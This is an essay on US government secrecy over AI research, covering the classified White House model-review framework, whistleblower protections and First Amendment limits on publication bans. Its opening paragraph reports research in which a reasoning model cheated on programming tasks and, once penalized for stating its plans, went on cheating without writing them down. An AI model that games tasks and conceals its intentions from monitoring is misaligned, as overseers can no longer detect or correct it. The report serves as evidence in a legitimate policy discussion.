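In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported an experiment with a model that wrote out its reasoning before acting and sometimes wrote down plans to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalized it for those plans, it often kept cheating without writing them down. Other developers could use this finding to avoid the same mistake, but a broad secrecy law could have kept it from them because it concerned how to train a frontier model.

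### Why officials classify too much

A narrow law might exempt such findings, but officials have strong reasons to read secrecy rules broadly. They may lose their careers for releasing something harmful but rarely suffer for classifying something harmless.

In 1997, a bipartisan commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan issued a unanimous report that described secrecy as a form of regulation in which the public cannot see what the government has regulated. The commission concluded that officials too often used classification to keep the public from understanding how they made policy, and argued that the most important secrets would be safer if the government kept fewer secrets overall. It wanted Congress to establish the classification system by statute, but Congress never did.

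Official figures suggest the classification system is still very large. Agencies estimated that they spent about $18.4 billion protecting classified information in 2017, and about 4.2 million people were eligible to see at least some of it in 2019. The government no longer counts its classification decisions, so nobody can say whether the number has risen or fallen.

No one knows how many of these secrets are unnecessary. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that it might be half. In its first two decades, the interagency panel that hears declassification appeals released at least part of roughly seven in ten documents it considered. People presumably appeal when they expect to win, so the share of all classified documents that could be released must be lower. Still, agencies that lose most appeals, at least in part, are not deciding carefully what to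 keep secret.

An AI secrecy law would depend on the same habits. If a classification guide listed "methods that reduce training costs", a cautious employee would mark as classified every experiment log that mentioned one.

### The unpublished framework

Governments can also keep the rules for AI secret, as the White House has done with its framework for voluntary model reviews under Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, and that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would learn the details, and companies not invited to the August 4 briefings had to guess at them.

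The contents matter to others besides the developers. Under the order, as published in the Federal Register, the government helps each developer choose the "trusted partners" that get a powerful model early, so it has a say in which banks or hospitals can use the model to find their own weaknesses first.

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often challenges the executive branch in court, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It also wanted to know which companies took part and what legal authority the government relied on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It sued on September 1. Its motion asked the court to order the agencies to hand over the records by September 30, with an index justifying anything they held back (Protect Democracy, 2026).

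A first batch of 132 pages arrived by mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of it blacked out, apart from details such as the names of two White House technology officials. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index:

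| Record | Length and date | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 pages, July 31 | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, and privileged policy or legal discussion |
| A draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 pages, May 24 | Privileged policy or legal discussion |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 pages, June 25 to September 17 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

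The 132 pages are blacked out, but the index lists 28 messages in 12 weeks, which suggests that officials were routinely approving the companies' early customers. The only record the government offered on its legal authority is a draft written nine days before the President signed the order.

The national security claim is also puzzling, because that exemption covers only properly classified information and the framework was reportedly unclassified in August. The reports may have been wrong, or officials may have classified the framework later. The Obama administration's order allows them to classify a document even after somebody has requested it, provided that a senior official takes part personally. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

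### Whether the framework needs to be secret

The government has good reasons to hide some of this. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticizes the order but accepts that publishing the tests could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. The government also says that the lists of trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists. Publishing the partner lists might also help hackers work out which organizations lack early access.

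These reasons hardly apply to the seven-page framework, unless it contains test details, which officials could black out. For example, a foreign hacker would gain nothing from knowing what rights a developer has if the government dislikes its model. The Semafor column that defends some secrecy suggests a less sinister explanation, that the government has not yet worked out much worth hiding. If so, publishing the framework would be embarrassing but harmless, and the order on classification forbids officials to classify anything merely to avoid embarrassment.

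Hickok mainly objects that nobody outside the process can check it. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, although Congress can still ask that office to investigate. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, so the largest companies know rules that their smaller competitors may one day have to meet.

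Allen fears that the administration could use the reviews to reward friendly companies and punish others. He also writes that the administration set up the process without any legal authority. This is an overstatement, because a President needs no statute to invite companies to cooperate, but the objection is much stronger if companies cannot really refuse. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and VandeHei's report that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models also suggests that cooperation is not really voluntary.

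Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the reviewers are any good. The Brennan Center notes that CISA, one of the three agencies in charge of the testing process, has lost a third of its staff. The Commerce Department's own AI testing center, CAISSI, used to publish its findings, but Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it had stopped. The center had no permanent leader, a budget of $10 million a year, and staff who had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Some people hope this reporting arrangement will bring the center more money and influence, but it will not bring back the published reports, which Congress began asking about in August.

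Outside pressure may be growing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies that had signed a separate AI accord with the administration agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could catch problems that a company would rather ignore, but the public will learn little if the auditors report only to the company. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. From January the chairs can issue subpoenas, which are stronger than information requests, though the administration may resist subpoenas too.

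### Whistleblowers

If courts and committees cannot get the facts, the public depends on insiders. US law gives insiders some protection if they report concerns involving classified information to the right official, but almost none if they tell the public.

A federal employee who sees a serious danger to public safety can normally tell anyone, including a journalist, and the law forbids the agency from retaliating. If the information is classified, the law protects the employee only for using approved channels, mainly inspectors general, the Office of Special Counsel and, under certain conditions, Congress. Intelligence staff and contractors' employees have separate and generally narrower rules.

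Even an employee who follows the rules can lose a security clearance, and with it any job in the field. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Later rules bar agencies from revoking clearances in retaliation and let inspectors general investigate complaints, but agency heads largely keep the final say.

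Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency, took his concerns about a wasteful surveillance program through approved channels, to the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional staff. He later talked to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, half of them under the Espionage Act, which has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. They dropped all ten charges the next year, and Drake, who had by then lost his career, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

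The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets engineers at private AI companies reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. It does not protect engineers who reveal one to report a model that is dangerous but legal. A 2025 California law goes further by barring large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

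If Congress made AI methods secret from birth, these engineers could face the same penalties as people who do classified work but lack their protections, most of which cover only people who work for the government or its contractors. Congress would have to write new protections. Nuclear law offers a model because it protects many workers who report safety violations, including employees of the Energy Department's contractors. But it excludes contractors in the naval reactor program, where safety depends most heavily on internal review.

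An AI law would also have to specify who could judge a warning. An inspector general's office can recognize fraud in a contract, but it may have nobody who can tell whether a new training method is teaching models to deceive their testers. An engineer who gave such a warning would need permission to show the evidence to an independent scientist able to assess it.

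## Would US free-speech law allow it?

A court might strike down an AI secrecy law even if Congress defined its scope narrowly, set a time limit and protected whistleblowers. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and scientific papers are speech. The government can usually stop its own employees from revealing its secrets, but it has much more trouble stopping private companies and universities from publishing their own results.

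### Why a publication ban faces the hardest test

American courts are more hostile to a ban on publication, known as a prior restraint, than to punishment afterward. If prosecutors charge an author after a paper appears, a jury can weigh the harm it did. A judge who is asked to ban a paper has to guess at the harm, and if the ban is granted, the public never sees the paper.

The doctrine comes from a 1931 case about the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis newspaper that had attacked the city's police chief. Local officials got a court order closing it, and the Supreme Court ruled for its editor, Jay Near. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Near v. Minnesota (1931)* calls the decision one of the pillars of American press freedom. The Court allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

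Forty years later the government tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled against it, six to three, in *New York Times Co. v. United States*. Justice Potter Stewart thought publication would probably do some harm, but could not say that it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

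Mark and Scher present this as the Court's own test, but it comes from Stewart's separate opinion, which only Justice Byron White joined. The majority's short joint opinion set no precise standard. Still, five of the nine justices would have required a test at least as strict as Stewart's, at any rate when Congress had passed no law allowing the ban. Besides Stewart and White, William Brennan would have required proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a ship at sea, and Hugo Black and William Douglas were even more hostile to prior restraints.

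Congress might try to avoid this test by making publication a crime instead of asking a judge to stop it in advance. White wrote that he could uphold criminal convictions on facts that would not justify an injunction, but he was discussing the government's own secrets. A law that punished companies for publishing their own research on certain subjects would still have to pass strict scrutiny, the usual test for laws that single out speech by its content. And if scientists needed officials to declassify their work before they could publish it, that would be a prior restraint in practice, even if nobody went to court.

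The main tests are roughly these:

| Type of restriction | What the government must show | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing a particular result | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm | An injunction against a paper on a training method |
| Law that restricts speech because of its content | A compelling interest, and a rule narrowly tailored to it | Criminal penalties for publishing instructions for a biological weapon |
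| Licensing system for speech | Clear standards, quick decisions, access to a court, and proof from the government when it refuses | Official approval before a developer releases a model |
| Rule aimed at what software does, whatever ideas it expresses | An important interest, and a rule substantially related to it | Limits on releasing model weights, if courts see them this way |

### The hydrogen bomb article

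In 1978 the editors of *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, asked the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons industry. Morland had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had no security clearance. He spent six months reading public sources, touring weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission and interviewing people who worked there. From this he worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb. He and the editors hoped that explaining the bomb would show how little the secrecy achieved and encourage public debate about nuclear weapons.

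The magazine sent the department a draft in February 1979 and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued on March 8.

The government's lawyers said the article contained some information that had never been public. They also argued more broadly that facts from public sources could become secret when combined, if the combination threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The magazine answered that any diligent person could find the same information. One of its witnesses, a physicist at a government laboratory, said a competent colleague could derive it from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Hans Bethe, whose article officials had censored in 1950, testified for the government that the design was not in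 the public literature.

Judge Robert Warren read written statements from the experts but did not let either side cross-examine them. Some hearings were closed, and Morland and the editors could not attend those because they had refused clearances that would have restricted what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances but then could not tell their clients what they had heard.

Warren first suggested mediation. When that produced no agreement, he banned publication of the disputed passages until a full trial. He explained in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) that the article contained concepts he could not find in public sources, and that he thought Morland's skill in choosing and connecting facts mattered. As an example of how people miss simple ideas, he described an oversight in French work on chain reactions in the late 1930s that no nuclear physicist noticed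 for about a year.

He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement from the article, but he thought a medium-sized country might use it to avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers case on three grounds. Those documents were historical, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no statute had authorized an injunction, whereas the Atomic Energy Act did here. The "disparity of risk" seems to have weighed most with him. A later court could correct a mistaken injunction, but mistakenly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war.

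The injunction lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a government report with detailed bomb design information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Warren ruled in June that officials had declassified the report by mistake and that this did not put it in the public domain. The magazine appealed. On September 16, the *Madison Press Connection*, a Wisconsin newspaper, printed a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had pieced together a bomb design as a hobby. The government then dropped the case because little was left to protect.

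*United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the October 1 decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, reads only "dismissed". Morland's article appeared in the November issue. The Justice Department announced the next year that it would not prosecute anyone.

The lawsuit itself also revealed information. A group of government scientists complained that official statements in the case had in effect confirmed Morland's design, which nobody could have confirmed from unclassified sources. A government that sued over an AI paper would run the same risk, because every rival would learn which paper to look for.

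### What the case settled about born secrets

Warren's ruling settled very little. He decided that the Act's ban on communicating Restricted Data covered a magazine with no government ties, that "communicating" included publishing, and that the provisions were not too vague or too broad. His decision is the best judicial support the government has for applying the born-secret rule to private people. But it was a preliminary ruling on whether the government was likely to win, and a single trial judge's decision does not bind other judges.

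Warren also found that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, and wrote that this would have justified an injunction even without the statute. He therefore did not have to decide whether the government could suppress privately created information just because it met the definition of "Restricted Data", even if publishing it would do no such harm. Most new information about nuclear materials is presumably of this kind.

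The judge also did not fully accept the government's argument about combining public facts. He relied on concepts that he thought were missing from public sources, so his reasoning would not cover an article, or an AI model's answer, that combined only public facts.

No appeals court reviewed any of this. Congressional committees later held hearings on the born-secret rule but did not change it. Warren repeated a warning from the Federation of American Scientists that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA.

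### Source code as speech

The next important cases concerned encryption software, which the government's export rules treated as a weapon in the early 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it along with its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. Officials told him he needed a license.

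In 1996 a federal trial court in California ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in 1999. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion without proper safeguards. The panel stressed that its decision was narrow and that much software is not expressive.

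*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. Lawyers can cite its reasoning, but no court has to follow it, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion later in 1999 so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. Mark and Scher say the government withdrew the case, but they overlook that the court had already withdrawn its own opinion.

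Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. A trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that source code is mainly functional. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. It added that judges should still consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. Unlike *Bernstein*, this decision is binding, but only in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, and most leading AI companies are in California.

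Courts have mostly sided with the government since then. They have upheld limits on software for breaking the copy protection on DVDs and allowed the prosecution of an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software. They usually accepted or assumed that code can be speech, but found that the government was regulating what the program did.

### How Mark and Scher apply this to AI

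Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers use to train and run AI models, because people write them in readable languages such as Python, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses. Weights are different because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, and they serve to instruct a machine. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect. A safer reading is that the court left the matter open, since Bernstein's case was about source code.

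They also suggest that research in a company may get less protection than research in a university, which would matter a lot because companies do most frontier research. But a company that publishes a paper on a training method is not advertising, and in 2011 the Supreme Court treated even the sale of prescription records to drug marketers as speech. A court would probably protect a scientific paper regardless of who paid for the work.

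*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) concludes that classifying private AI research would lead to classic prior restraints, which courts presume unconstitutional. A licensing system for models would face an easier test if it included the safeguards in the table. Mark wrote most of this analysis on a fellowship. MIRI's notice for the paper describes the subject as outside its governance team's expertise and the analysis as a starting point.

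If they are right, the law gives the strongest protection to publishing the methods used to produce a model's weights, which advocates of secrecy most want to hide. Congress would have great difficulty stopping a scientist from publishing those methods. It could restrict the release of the weights fairly easily, but most leading companies already keep their best weights private.

Civil liberties groups reject even the part about weights. EFF, a digital rights group that fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, argued in 2026 that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech problems. Lawfare, a legal publication, quotes a comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which warned that export controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". (The Lawfare article itself argues that there is no general right to distribute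 weights.)

The groups have a point, but their argument is much stronger for a university's experimental model than for a commercial one whose users never look inside it. Researchers publish weights so that others can study and modify them, and some scientists try to work out what individual parts of a model do. A researcher who releases a small model alongside a paper is communicating with other researchers. Even if weights are speech, courts could still allow limits aimed at what the model does, as they have with other software. EFF itself accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation.

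### Whether an uncertain danger can be immediate

Suppose a company plans to publish a method that halves the cost of training, and the government asks a judge to stop it. Before the paper could lead to harm, someone would have to read it, obtain enough chips, train a dangerous model and then misuse it or lose control of it. Justice Brennan wrote that the First Amendment tolerates no prior restraint based on "surmise or conjecture", and he had much shorter chains of events in mind.

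The government's best argument comes from *United States v. Progressive*. A country that read Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb would still have needed years and a large industry to build one. Judge Warren blocked publication anyway, because he counted speeding up that work as a harm in itself. By the same reasoning, publishing a cheaper training method does harm on the day it appears, because rivals can start using it at once.

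This is a very loose reading of "immediate", since almost any useful technical paper helps some hostile country do something sooner. The argument about disparity of risk has a similar fault, because it can justify suppressing nearly anything if officials describe a bad enough catastrophe. Warren knew that hydrogen bombs existed and what they did, but Mark and Scher found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even extinction, and expect courts to want hard evidence.

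Later events have also failed to support Warren's prediction. Experts still dispute whether any further country has developed a hydrogen bomb since 1979, and nobody has shown that Morland's article helped a country build one. That may be because building the factories was always the harder part, as Warren recognized.

Mark and Scher find some support in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. But the law applied to people working with those groups, and the Court emphasized that Americans could still say what they liked independently of the groups. *Holder* therefore supports a ban on privately teaching AI methods to a listed enemy much better than a ban on publishing those methods.

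Publishing a working attack on a widely used cipher comes closest to publishing the movements of troop ships. Criminals could use the attack within days, and nobody could make the messages they read secret again. If OpenAI or Anthropic decided to publish the methods they withheld in 2026, the government would have a serious case for an injunction. But its lawyers would have to explain that its public reassurance about the discoveries in December was true only while the methods stayed secret.

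### What Congress would have to do

A President who wanted to classify private AI research without a new law would face obstacles besides the First Amendment, including the Pentagon Papers decision. In that case, Justice Byron White would not accept such a sweeping power to block publication, at least without legislation, and Justice Thurgood Marshall thought it would be wrong for courts to ban what Congress had declined to prohibit.

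The other is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used it to reject a plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. The Environmental Protection Agency could set emission standards for power plants, but the Court found no clear permission from Congress to restructure the energy market. In 2024, the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

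Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to an AI licensing system. It would surely apply to secrecy for AI research too. The government might reply that courts should interpret its powers more broadly in national security matters, but it would still need a statute for them to interpret. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden used in 2023 to require reports about large training runs, is a poor candidate because it helps the government obtain defense supplies and has no provision for stopping people from sharing ideas.

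Export law is the most tempting substitute, as the order against Anthropic's models showed, but it exempts published information and so doesn't restrict the papers. If the Commerce Department removed that exemption for AI methods, it would be defending a rule much like the one Bernstein challenged.

Congress would therefore have to say clearly that an agency may restrict privately produced research, and on which subjects. Including findings about the danger would help, since White wanted legislation based on Congress's "own investigations and findings". Short holds with quick access to a judge would also be easier to defend than open-ended secrecy, although Brennan objected even to temporary bans. Courts could still strike down such a law, because a statute cannot override the First Amendment.

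Companies might also claim compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property taken for public use, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. But a company that could keep using a secret training method would retain most of the method's commercial value, which would weaken its claim. The claim would be stronger if the law banned using the method, or if officials passed it to inspectors who leaked it. Even then, courts often let governments impose costly safety rules without paying compensation. Congress could avoid some of these lawsuits by promising compensation, as it did for patent secrecy orders. That promise would do little for a university scientist, because a suppressed paper may have no market value even if its suppression ended the scientist's career.

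### Contracts, grants and clearances

The government has far more freedom to restrict speech when people agree to secrecy in return for something. Even in the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Marshall considered the President's power to discipline employees who leak and to take precautions against leaks undisputed. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim the book contained classified information, but it took all his profits.

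An AI engineer who accepts a security clearance makes a similar bargain, as does a company that signs a classified contract. Both agree to the limits, usually to gain access to secrets that the government had no duty to share, and both can avoid the limits by turning down the work.

Courts are a little less certain to uphold secrecy clauses in grants. A university can refuse money that comes with such a clause, but in 1991 a federal trial court struck down one that required Stanford researchers to get permission before publishing early results on an artificial heart. That project had nothing to do with national security. A clause covering dangerous AI research would be more likely to survive, particularly if it named the results it covered.

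The government also cannot use its contracts to punish a company for what it says. EFF reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous killing or for spying on Americans. A court blocked the sanctions with a preliminary injunction. EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, describes the sanctions as retaliation.

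Informal requests can also amount to censorship. In 1963, the U.S. Supreme Court decided a case about a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable books. The commission could not ban anything, but it mentioned possible prosecution and police officers followed up, so the distributors stopped selling the books. The Court treated this as censorship, and in 1971 it quoted the case when it wrote of a "heavy presumption" against prior restraints. The NSA's request that AI companies pause their cryptography research would be lawful if they were free to refuse. If officials had hinted that refusal would delay approval of the next model, a company could argue that the request was an order.
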